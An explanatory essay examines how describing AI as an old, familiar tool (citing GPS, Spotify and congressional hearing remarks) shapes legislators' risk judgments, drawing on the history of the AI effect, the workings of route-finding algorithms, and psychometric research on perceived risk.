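# How calling AI a familiar old technology shapes lawmakers' risk judgments

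## What the claim says and where lawmakers hear it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with human intelligence, such as recognising speech, planning a route or writing an essay. Legislators deciding whether to regulate it often hear that they already know it, because it is decades old, is a tool like any other, or is something they use every day. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, made the last of these claims in February 2018, when he opened a hearing as chairman of a House subcommittee on information technology. He said that Hollywood's portrayal of AI was inaccurate and that "many of us are already using it every single day", citing Spotify's song recommendations and digital assistants that report the weather (House Oversight Committee, *Game Changers*, hearing transcript, 2018).

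Hurd had just said that the subcommittee needed to understand AI's risks as well as its rewards. But he then replaced the image of a film robot with that of a song recommendation, which is much less alarming. He also shifted from understanding AI to using it, and people can use a technology without understanding it. In its notice for the hearing, the House Oversight Committee warned that few people in government or business clearly understood AI.

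Communication scholars call this kind of selection framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. People can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though many frames serve only some of these purposes. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was described as leaving 400 people certain to die, 22 percent chose it, although the outcomes were identical. The experiment doesn't apply directly to Hurd's case,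 because a listener who thinks of Spotify and one who thinks of a film robot have different machines in mind.

Two framings matter most here. Continuity framing presents AI as an extension of something already known, so existing experience and rules seem to apply. Novelty framing presents it as a break with earlier technology, so they seem a poor guide. The choice of framing can affect all four of Entman's functions. If AI is seen as more software, the problem is ordinary misuse, the person who misuses it is both the cause and to blame, and the remedy is existing law on fraud or discrimination. If AI is seen as a break, attention moves to the system and its developer, and new rules look more natural.

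But either side of the argument over regulation can use either framing. The claim that existing law applies can be a reason to enforce that law more strictly. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a critical reading of six Senate hearings, cites the media scholar Nathan Schneider's argument that calling a technology new can stall regulation. If it is wholly new, the argument goes, perhaps only those who fully understand it may regulate it, which gives influence to the companies that build it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which combined interviews with a statistical analysis of writing about AI, found many other frames and grouped them by whether they concerned the components of AI systems, their contexts of use, their change over time or their social issues.

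Continuity framing comes in three common forms:

- The age claim: AI has existed for decades.
- The tool claim: AI is an ordinary instrument, like electricity or a calculator, and its effects depend on its user.
- The everyday-use claim: people already rely on AI, for example in navigation, music recommendations or fraud detection.

Speakers combine the claims that AI is old, that people already use it, and that it is a tool. Rep. Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, told a June 2019 hearing on the ethics of AI that the term dated from the 1950s, and within two sentences was talking about weather forecasts and directions from Siri. The claims are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. Historians can check AI's age, and engineers can check whether a phone uses it. The tool claim is harder to test because it is mostly about responsibility.

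That claim is also much older than the current debate. Leach cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 about a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. The tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on the machine. In Winner's account, the belief that technologies are neutral tools led many people to dismiss the critics as enemies of progress. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Leach also quotes, uses the word "tool" for a different purpose. She objects to the term AI because it makes software sound like an autonomous thinking entity, when she thinks people should see tools that companies make and use. She wants to hold the makers accountable, whereas the usual tool claim puts responsibility on the user.

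### One word, several technologies

Whether any of these claims is true depends on what "AI" refers to, and the word covers systems that work very differently.

The oldest kind is the rule-based program. People write down the rules ("if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease") and the computer applies them. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until it fits a large set of examples. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, can use past transactions to learn patterns that no employee wrote down. Generative models are machine-learning models that produce new text, images, sound or computer code. "Agent" now usually means a generative model that software runs repeatedly and connects to other programs, so that it can search the web, edit files or send messages in pursuit of a goal. These categories overlap, and one product may contain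 several.

A second distinction is between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, which Baird illustrated with the example of getting directions through Siri. General AI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The boundary is not sharp. Leach points out that companies that say they are building "artificial general intelligence" define it differently. Google's definition refers to human cognitive abilities, and OpenAI's to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A large language model that translates, writes software and answers legal questions is clearly not narrow in Baird's sense, whether or not it meets either company's definition. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier AI.

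"AI is decades old" is true of the research field and of rule-based programs, but not of agents that can carry out a long software project. "We already use AI every day" was true of recommendation systems in 2018. It is now also true of chatbots, which makes the claim stronger and less obviously reassuring. What counts as AI also shifts because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is understood, a tendency known as the AI effect.

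A claim established for one kind of AI system can mislead when a listener applies it to another. Leach reports that Bender makes this complaint about hype, saying that promoters cite the benefits of specific, well-defined technologies to justify building general ones, which then get credit they have not earned. Reassurance can mislead in the same way. Years of harmless song recommendations are decent evidence about song recommenders but very weak evidence about an agent with access to a company's files, even though both are called AI.

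### How a hearing works

Much of this talk reaches Congress through committee hearings. Ban, Park and You (2025) explain in *How Congress Gathers Information* that members are not experts in most of the subjects they legislate on and rely on outsiders for information. Congress had more technical help of its own until 1995, when a reform led by a new Republican majority in the House eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2022) studied 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and found that the committees that had relied most on in-house information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the office closed. A quick comparison of AI with a calculator is probably more persuasive when fewer people in the room can dispute it, though that study did not test this.

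The committee chair has the final say over who testifies. Staff identify candidates and often interview them beforehand. Committees generally try for a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who hold a particular one, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. In the House, the minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day. It rarely invokes this right formally because the majority usually agrees, after negotiation, to invite some of the minority's choices, according to the Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025).

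House witnesses file a written statement in advance where possible, then give only a brief oral summary. Hurd put his witnesses under oath and gave them five minutes each. A one-line comparison is easier to keep in a summary that short than a distinction between four kinds of software. Sometimes testimony is only written. When a medical emergency kept a Carnegie Mellon professor from a June 2018 hearing, the chairwoman entered his written testimony in the record, according to the transcript of the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence*.

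Before any witness speaks, the chair makes an opening statement, and the senior member of the other party usually does too. This is where Hurd and Baird made their remarks. Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, did something similar in the Congress that began in 2025. Her opening statement, in a transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives, started with smartphones, weather prediction, medicines and crop yields, and then compared the race for leadership in AI to earlier contests over space and nuclear technology. Lawmakers, in other words, are often the ones telling other lawmakers that AI is familiar. (Mace's second comparison is also to something known, and hardly a comforting one.)

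After witnesses testify, House rules give each member five minutes to question each one, and a committee may take testimony with as few as two members present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The transcript of Hurd's hearing lists only seven members as present, six of the subcommittee's twelve and one visiting colleague.

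The committee decides what happens next. To move a bill, it normally holds a markup, the meeting where members amend the text, and then reports the bill to the full chamber. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), nobody has to base a bill on testimony, and a committee doesn't have to hold a markup after a hearing. In most cases, a committee can also act on a bill without holding a hearing.

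Still, Ban and colleagues cite earlier research in which information aired at hearings, and witnesses' disputes over how to frame an issue, affected bills and legislative outcomes. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2006 guide *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, interest groups get involved at this stage partly to frame issues early, and lobbyists believe that testifying works. Ban and colleagues also found that committees turn more to universities, think tanks and government officials when no bill is under consideration, and more to unions, trade associations and membership groups when one is. They argue that a chair who has not yet committed to a position has more reason to learn. If so, a framing can probably influence members most at an exploratory hearing like Hurd's, where they are still deciding what the subject is.

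### From a statement to a law

For continuity framing to affect legislation by making AI seem safer, a legislator must hear or read the claim that AI is a familiar old technology and then lower their risk judgment, meaning their estimate of how likely and how bad the harms of AI are. That lower estimate must then change a legislative choice, such as whether to sponsor a bill, weaken an amendment or vote no.

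Each step can fail. A listener may ignore the comparison, or already believe it. Entman warned that a frame found in a text may not influence the audience, because people bring their own ideas to what they hear. The last step can fail because a risk judgment is different from support for a given law. A senator who thinks AI very dangerous may still oppose a licensing bill as unworkable, while another who thinks the danger small may vote for it because constituents want it. Continuity framing can also affect support for a law without changing how worried a lawmaker is, by persuading them that an existing agency can deal with the problem.

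Even the first link is hard to establish from Leach's material. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing in the series, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. Leach's interpretation is that Blumenthal absorbed an industry claim and lost its caveat. Leach may be right, but Blumenthal could have picked up the idea from a newspaper or his staff, and senators don't always say in public what they believe. The example is also about AI's benefits, so although it shows that qualifications can be dropped between one hearing and the next, it doesn't show whether comparing AI with Spotify makes anyone less afraid.

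A speaker's motive, the truth of the statement and its effect therefore need separate judgments. House rules help somewhat in judging motive. Nongovernmental witnesses must disclose relevant federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any fiduciary role in an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the rule lists no similar duty to disclose private domestic funding. Even a complete disclosure would not settle whether the testimony was correct. A chip company's executive has an interest in light regulation and may also be right that banks use machine learning to catch fraud. Motive also can't be inferred from the claim itself. At Hurd's hearing, Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also said that AI was increasingly part of everyday life, but she said it to introduce a warning about biased software in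 lending and sentencing.

A statement's accuracy also doesn't determine its effect on lawmakers. They can misjudge the risk from frontier models after hearing an accurate statement about narrow AI, or hear an inaccurate statement without changing their votes. Hearing records are poor evidence of this effect. A chair who already opposes new rules can invite witnesses who call AI an ordinary tool, and the committee may then let the bill die. The outcome would match the testimony, even though the testimony might have changed nobody's mind.

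## The AI effect and the example of GPS

People who make the everyday-use claim often cite navigation. Baird's example in 2019 was getting directions from Siri. The technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2016) wrote that AI was moving into work once reserved for people, and his examples included another writer's remark that drivers now "silently obey the instructions of the voice from the G.P.S." Plenty of drivers wouldn't think of that voice as AI, though it would take surveys to find out how many. A navigation app combines several technologies, and the best-known method for one of its tasks was developed in an AI laboratory in the 1960s but is mostly no longer called AI.

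### How techniques lose the name

AI researchers were already joking about this in 1970, the date of the earliest known version according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*. Bertram Raphael, a computer scientist at the Stanford Research Institute, reportedly called AI "a collective name for problems" that nobody yet knew how to solve properly with a computer. The British researcher Donald Michie published the remark a year later. Taken literally, it means that AI can never succeed, because a problem stops counting as AI once somebody solves it.

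Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of AI's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), observed the AI effect. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a fairly informal problem, critics replied "but that's not thinking". The 2004 edition also describes an "odd paradox". Programs that worked were "soon assimilated into whatever application domain they were found to be useful in", where they went largely unnoticed, and AI researchers were left with the problems they hadn't solved.

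A critic who says a checkers program doesn't think is making a judgment about intelligence, while a bank that buys a program and calls it fraud detection may have no view on intelligence. The best-known version of the joke blurs this distinction. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler. But Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", as Galanos (2023) points out in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. Hofstadter's wording is about what belongs to a research field, whereas Tesler's is about what people will accept as intelligence.

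A similar saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who gave the field its name in the 1950s. Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit him, relying on a 2012 article by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, could trace the attribution back only to October 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited the line to McCarthy, who had just died. By then the idea had been circulating for forty years. O'Toole's list includes an anonymous "If it's useful, it isn't AI" from 1982, and a 1985 remark by Severo Ornstein that thoroughly solved problems become "just another computer program". McCarthy may well have said something similar (Edward Geist credits him with the term "AI effect" itself, according to Wikipedia),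 but O'Toole found no record from McCarthy's lifetime that attributes the saying to him.

O'Toole illustrates the tendency with symbolic mathematics. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factor polynomials, differentiate, and integrate, and they made so much progress that the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms.

*Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report by AI100, a panel that Stanford University convened, describes the AI effect as a regular cycle: AI research brings a new technology into common use, people get used to it and stop considering it AI, and newer technology emerges. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a member of the panel, had complained in 2002 that once people understand a piece of AI, they dismiss it as just computation. Brooks also thought that the field had started with an odd idea of what was hard. Judging by its early projects, he wrote, researchers took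 intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, and left out what a child of four or five does without effort.

### Why people take the name away

One explanation is psychological. Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and so can't easily imagine one without the other. When a machine performs really well, they deny that it is intelligent because they are sure it isn't self-aware. Krašovec contrasts this with the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1966 chatbot whose users grew attached to it and credited it with feelings. In his account, people can play along with a weak program as they do with a puppet, because they are in no danger of really believing in it, but a strong program makes them uncomfortable playing along.

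Krašovec's main case is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game go in 2016. Shortly before the match, computer scientists thought a win was at least a decade away, and commentators treated go as a game of creative intuition that calculation couldn't master. Afterwards, several critics of AI described the achievement very differently. James Bridle classed go and chess as narrow puzzles and contrasted them with imagination. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri stressed that the rules of go are fixed. Kate Crawford explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as statistical analysis at scale, and Meredith Broussard wrote that the program wasn't intelligent because it had no consciousness. In his best reply, which is to Crawford, Krašovec writes that Lee's brain was firing billions of neurons during the match, and that nobody would conclude from this that Lee played without intelligence.

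Krašovec's case is less clear-cut than he suggests. The critics he quotes from after 2016 aren't the people he cites from before it, so he hasn't shown that anyone changed their mind. Changing one's mind can also be reasonable. If a program without human intuition beats a champion, perhaps go needs less intuition than people had supposed. Krašovec himself denies that some AI is intelligent. He defines intelligence as the ability to make effective autonomous decisions based on sensing an environment, and he calls early rule-based AI unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. By that standard, most of the route finding in a navigation app would be unintelligent too.

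Galanos offers a less psychological explanation. His doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh combines documents on AI since 1955 with interviews of 25 specialists in Britain, who appear under invented names. One of them, a robotics researcher, argued much as Krašovec does that long division put a person among the world's elite 500 years ago, but nobody today thinks a computer especially intelligent for doing it millions of times a second. Others described dropping the name AI for reasons of money and reputation. In 1973, a critical report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill had helped to dry up British funding. The government began spending again in the 1980s through the Alvey programme, but an engineer who received some of the money said "we weren't allowed to call it AI", so his group built an "intelligent knowledge base design support system" instead. Another interviewee,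 who could choose the title of her master's degree in 2000, picked informatics because artificial intelligence "sounded so old fashioned".

The methods behind today's systems also went by other names for years. Galanos notes that the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't mention AI in its three pages. The first two papers on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that later helped set off the current boom, don't mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. A veteran of rule-based AI told Galanos he found it ironic that machine learning researchers, who had wanted to keep their distance from AI in the 1980s, were now taking it over.

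Drawing on an essay by Stephanie Dick, Artzi's note *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025) reports that machine learning researchers didn't choose the label "AI" but had it brought in from outside by funding programmes and publicity. The label had been a selling point from the beginning. Artzi quotes McCorduck's account of how McCarthy co-edited a book under the sober title *Automata Studies*, was disappointed to receive mostly narrow mathematical papers, and argued for a name that would set his own interests apart. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the label a marketing term, meant to tie together diverse problems and appeal to funders.

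The AI label's bad reputation may also have been deserved. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the history of technology sold as AI before the 2010s as mainly one of disappointment. Systems impressed people on small laboratory problems and then failed in practical use, and when computers mastered chess, they used techniques of little relevance to anything else. On this view, engineers who avoided the term often did so simply because products sold under it had a poor record. Both accounts can be true, since a field can have many failures and still get too little credit for its successes.

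A technology can sound less worrying when people stop calling it AI. In *History of AI and Internet*, a mailing-list discussion from June 2026, one contributor insisted that large language models do not think: "Rather they COMPUTE." A program that wrongly deletes a company's files does the same damage whether or not it thinks, so this claim is not much reason to relax, though a listener could easily take it as one.

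Speakers who make the everyday-use claim reverse the AI effect by calling software AI again long after it has become ordinary. There is a respectable argument for doing this. If successful systems keep losing the name, only unproven and alarming ones will still carry it, and people who look only at those will judge AI too harshly. Including the successes corrects the record, but it also adds evidence about one sort of system to a debate that may be about another.

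### What is inside a navigation app

Strictly speaking, GPS is only the American satellite system that lets a receiver calculate its position, and it does not need AI. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver subtracts the time a signal was sent from the time it arrived, then multiplies the difference by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, to get its distance from the satellite. If the signal took 0.07 seconds, the satellite is about 21,000 kilometres away.

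One such distance puts the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Distances to two more satellites narrow this to two points, and one of them is normally nowhere near the ground. The complication is the receiver's own cheap clock, because an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. So the receiver listens to a fourth satellite and treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite,

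measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

and four of these equations are enough to find the receiver's three coordinates and the error. This is geometry and very good timekeeping. A manufacturer can add machine learning to deal with signals that bounce off buildings, for instance, but receivers worked long before anybody did.

GPS locates the car, but finding a route to work is a separate search problem, and that problem does have a real connection with AI. Raphael, who made the 1970 remark, belonged to the Artificial Intelligence Group at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1968, he and two colleagues published the search algorithm A* (pronounced "A star"). According to Wikipedia, A* grew out of Shakey, a project to build a mobile robot that could plan its own actions.

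Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, explain it with a map of cities and roads. Mathematicians already had methods that were certain to find the shortest route but paid little attention to how much computing they took. AI researchers had shortcuts that used special knowledge of a problem and usually came without a guarantee. A* combines the two. It gives each place *n* on the map a score,

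f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. For the estimate the authors suggest the airline distance, since no road can be shorter than a straight line. The algorithm repeatedly takes the place with the lowest score, follows the roads out of it and updates the scores of the places they lead to. It stops when the place with the lowest score is the destination.

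Suppose that a driver wants to get from Home to the Office, 10 kilometres away in a straight line. Roads lead from Home to a quarry, a bridge and a market. From the bridge a winding road runs 8 kilometres to the Office, and from the market a straight one runs 5. The quarry lies in the wrong direction. After the first step the scores, in kilometres, are these:

| Place | g: by road from Home | h: straight line to the Office | f = g + h |
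|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Market | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Quarry | 3 | 13 | 16 |

The bridge has the lowest score, so A* checks it first and finds a route to the Office of 7 + 8 = 15 kilometres. The search continues because the market's score is 14, so a shorter route might run through it. A* checks the market next and finds a route of 9 + 5 = 14 kilometres. The Office now has a score of 14 + 0, the lowest on the map, so the search ends. The algorithm never explores the roads beyond the quarry, because any route that way must be at least 16 kilometres long.

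Both parts of the sum are necessary. A search that used only h would go from the bridge straight to the Office and return a 15-kilometre route, which is not the shortest. Nilsson's original proposal for Shakey also ignored the distance from the start, and Raphael suggested using the sum. A search that used only g, in effect the method Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, would find the shortest route but would explore the quarry first because it is closest to Home.

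Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest route as long as h never overestimates the remaining distance. Until the algorithm has found the best route, some place on that route is still waiting to be examined, and its score is no higher than the route's true length. In the example, the market was still waiting, with a score of 14, when A* found the 15-kilometre route, so A* could not accept that longer route. Hart and colleagues also proved that, under some mild further assumptions, A* examines the fewest places needed to guarantee the shortest route.

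Anybody could carry out this procedure with a pencil. The programmer supplies its only built-in knowledge, that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, and the program doesn't learn from the routes it finds. In 1968 this was AI research. AI textbooks still teach it, so it hasn't entirely lost the name, but drivers just see a line on a map.

Large route planners have also moved on from plain A*. Google Maps and many other systems use contraction hierarchies, a technique from 2008, according to *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024). The technique is fast because the software prepares the map in advance. It ranks places by importance and removes them one at a time, least important first, adding a shortcut wherever a removal would break the shortest route between places that remain. In the example, removing the bridge requires no shortcut, because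 the route through the market is shorter. Removing the market does require one, so the software adds a direct 14-kilometre link between Home and the Office.

*Space-Efficient, Fast and Exact Routing in Time-Dependent Road Networks* (2019) explains that when a driver asks for directions, the software runs Dijkstra's method from both ends at once, moving only towards more important places until the two searches meet. This can be orders of magnitude faster than searching the original map. A* and contraction hierarchies each extend Dijkstra's method separately, so the AI laboratory may have contributed less to a lawmaker's phone than the story of A* suggests.

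Arrival times are different because no simple formula gives the speed of traffic, so the software does learn from examples. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Google had already put into service. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many simple, connected calculations. In a graph neural network, the calculations follow a web of connections, in this case between pieces of road, so that conditions on one stretch can affect the estimate for the next. The network cut bad arrival estimates by more than 40 percent in cities like Sydney, compared with the system it replaced. Almost anybody today would call this software AI, and its usual mistake is to give a wrong arrival time that makes somebody late.

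The newest part is the chat assistant, which uses Google's Gemini model. Google began adding it to navigation in Google Maps in late 2025, so that drivers can ask aloud for things like a cheap restaurant along the route. The product that speakers use as an example of tame AI now includes a generative model related to the ones legislators are arguing about.

Writers have used even the voice that reads out the turns to illustrate opposing views of what counts as AI. Wladawsky-Berger's example treated obeying it as a kind of conversation with a computer. Galanos uses it to explain the opposite view, which he finds in the philosopher John Haugeland's 1985 book on AI. On that view, a device that announces a right turn in 100 metres is only simulating a person who gives directions, and that shouldn't count as intelligence. Galanos also observes that people can easily dismiss almost any component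 of an AI system as just an algorithm when they look at it separately. They would be right about satellite positioning, but saying the same of the arrival-time model would apply the AI effect to a system that is only a few years old.

### From safe navigation to safe AI

Speakers who mention GPS rarely spell out an argument. If the example is there to reassure, the argument presumably goes like this:

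1. GPS uses AI.
2. GPS is acceptably safe.
3. So AI is acceptably safe.

Arguing from the safety of GPS to the safety of AI changes the meaning of "AI" partway through. "GPS uses AI" is true if anything in the app belongs to the wide family of techniques that have at some time been called AI. "AI is acceptably safe" is a claim about the whole family or, at a hearing on frontier models, about its newest and most capable members. Similarly, aspirin is a chemical and is acceptably safe, but it doesn't follow that chemicals in general are. People who fear AI can make the same mistake in reverse, by arguing from the danger of an autonomous weapon to the danger of AI in general. Bender warns that discussions of AI without a working definition risk incoherence, and readers can agree with this without sharing her low opinion of language models.

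A more careful speaker might try to save the argument by sticking to one part of the app. Whether this works may depend on which part they choose, because the parts differ in how far they count as AI and in what their safety records cover.

| Part of the app | Does it count as AI? | What its record is about |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | No | Decades of timing and geometry |
| Route search | By descent, and in textbooks | Decades of searching maps by fixed rules |
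| Arrival times | Yes, machine learning | Several years of predicting one number |
| Chat assistant | Yes, a generative model | About a year of answering drivers' questions |

The parts of GPS with a long record, such as the satellites, contain the least AI, while the newer software, which is most like a frontier model, has the shortest record. A speaker who cites GPS as a familiar example of AI is applying the satellites' long record to the newer software.

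The premise that GPS is acceptably safe seems right on the whole, although drivers do occasionally follow bad directions into trouble. One reason is that a navigation app only gives advice. The driver can see the road, ignore a foolish instruction and usually discover a mistake within minutes. These protections come from how people use the app, so they may be missing when the same techniques are used elsewhere. An engineer could use the same A* algorithm to plan the path of an armed drone. Likewise, a language model that suggests restaurants can do little harm, but the same model can do a great deal if it has permission to move money or run code on a company's servers.

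A better version of the argument relies on analogy rather than proof. Many systems that people have called AI turned out fine, so the next one probably will too. The strength of the analogy depends on how similar the systems are, and AI100 offers a way to compare them. Its panel placed a pocket calculator and a human brain on the same spectrum of intelligence, which a defender of the tool claim might cite, and said that they differ in scale, speed, degree of autonomy and generality.

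But a route finder and a modern AI agent differ greatly on the same measures. The route finder does one task, finding a route, and only when somebody asks. The agent can take on many kinds of task, and it may work for hours without a person checking each step. The route finder lacks autonomy and generality, which are a large part of what worries people about frontier models. Even in 2016, the panel itself added that simple devices like the calculator "bear little resemblance to today's AI".

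Galanos thinks that navigation systems are self-contained enough for an observer to follow them from early hopes through disappointment to routine use. He thinks this isn't true of AI at large, because people keep applying the name to different technologies. If he is right, the smooth adoption of navigation systems is a poor guide to what will happen with AI as a whole.

GPS is therefore weak evidence about whether frontier models are safe or dangerous. Anyone who thinks they are safe has to argue from tests of the models or from experience with similar systems.

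The example does support the weaker conclusion that not all AI is dangerous, provided that a route finder counts as AI and is acceptably safe. This matters for drafting, because a rule that required a licence or an audit for all AI would also cover harmless software. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission listed search and planning among the techniques of AI, which would include A*, and opponents of AI bills often complain that the definitions are too broad. But legislators can fix an overbroad rule by narrowing it. They can accept everything true in the GPS example, exempt route finders from a bill and still vote to regulate frontier models.

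## How familiarity changes judged risk

Psychologists have studied familiarity and risk since the 1970s and have found only a weak link, with more familiar things sometimes seeming riskier. Speakers who compare AI with GPS presumably expect familiar things to seem safer, and some do. Most drivers, for example, think little about the danger of a car they use every day. But in a 2013 survey, Americans rated handguns, which are also familiar, the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies.

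### How psychologists measure judged risk

Researchers who study risk perception mainly use the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards numerically and the researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) applied it to 30 items, including bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power. Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) defended this kind of research by arguing that regulators who don't understand how people think about risk may adopt well-meant policies that fail.

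Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. Some participants began by ranking the 30 items by the risk of dying. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Average scores ranged from 17 for food colouring, food preservatives and contraceptives to 77 for handguns.

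All 75 then rated every item on nine seven-point scales. They rated, for example, how precisely the people exposed to a risk know it, and whether the risks are "new and novel ones, or old and familiar ones". Averaging the ratings gives a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale.

Many of the columns overlap. When participants rated a risk as new, for instance, they usually also thought the people exposed to it didn't understand it. Factor analysis replaces overlapping columns with a few composite scores, called factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber needed only two factors to account for 84 percent of the variation in the table. The loadings below, which can range from −1 to 1, show how closely each scale follows each factor.

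| A high score on the scale means that the risk is | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Not known to the people exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Not known to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic (kills many at once) | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

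Researchers name a factor after the scales that load heavily on it. Unknown risk is how new, unobservable or poorly understood a hazard seems, and dread risk is how terrible it feels. The squared loadings in the unknown column add up to 4.23 out of a possible 9, so unknown risk accounts for 47 percent of the variation. Dread risk accounts for 37 percent.

The last step is to predict the overall risk scores from the two factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber's best-fitting formula was

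perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × unknown + 4.36 × dread

where a zero on either factor is the average for the 30 hazards. Take an imaginary technology that is one unit more unknown than average and two units more dreaded. Its predicted score is 35.3 − 4.48 + 8.72, or about 39.5. Now suppose that a speaker makes it thoroughly familiar, so that it drops to one unit below average on unknown risk, but leaves dread alone. The prediction becomes 35.3 + 4.48 + 8.72 = 48.5. Familiarity has raised the judged risk by nine points.

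Across these 30 hazards, the unfamiliar ones seemed less risky, so the research doesn't support the claim that unfamiliar things seem riskier. The obscure hazards on the list happened to be mostly mild, such as food colouring and spray cans, while handguns, smoking and motor vehicles are well understood and known to kill many people. Because the formula compares different hazards, it doesn't show what happens when one person becomes more familiar with one technology, or that Hurd's remark about Spotify made his colleagues more afraid. AI also wasn't on the list, and many people see it as both poorly understood and potentially catastrophic, a combination that was rare among the 30.

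### Newness and dread

The common-sense expectation that newer hazards seem riskier has more support when newness is considered separately. Fox-Glassman and Weber also predicted risk from all nine scales at once. With the other eight scales held constant, a hazard rated one point newer scored 14.4 points higher, but a hazard whose risks were rated one point better known to the people exposed scored 17.3 points higher. Continuity framing normally suggests both that AI is old and that listeners know it. If it made AI seem one point older and its risks one point better known, the predicted risk would rise by about 3 points. Neither estimate is very reliable, since nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards leave a lot of room for chance.

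The newness scale also concerns the age of the risk, which may differ from the age of the technology. Vaccination is more than two centuries old, yet participants rated its risks as newer than those of the average item on the list. A senator can accept that AI research began in the 1950s and still think an AI agent with access to a bank's computers poses a new danger.

Older data point to a small role for familiarity. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, analysed ratings of the same 30 hazards by 95 laypeople, including students and members of a business club. Across the hazards, judged risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread, 0.71 with how likely an accident was to be fatal, and 0.05 with familiarity. Dread by itself can therefore account for 46 percent of the differences in judged risk (the square of its correlation), and familiarity for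 about a quarter of one percent.

They then compared people judging the same hazard, to see whether, for example, those who found pesticides more familiar also considered them less risky. This is closer to the situation in a hearing room. Averaged over the 30 hazards, the correlation between familiarity and judged risk was −0.09, against 0.19 for dread and 0.26 for fatality. For nuclear power, the correlation with familiarity was −0.01. Correlations of this kind are bound to be low because careless answers and personal habits in using the scales add noise, but the same noise affected dread, which still correlated more strongly with judged risk.

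Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities. Newness predicted both dread and judged risk when they tested it alone, but it predicted almost nothing once they added other traits, such as the threat to future generations and the potential for catastrophe. People may worry about new technologies largely because the new ones in these surveys also seemed capable of lasting or widespread damage. If so, telling them that a technology is older than they thought would leave most of their reasons for worry in place.

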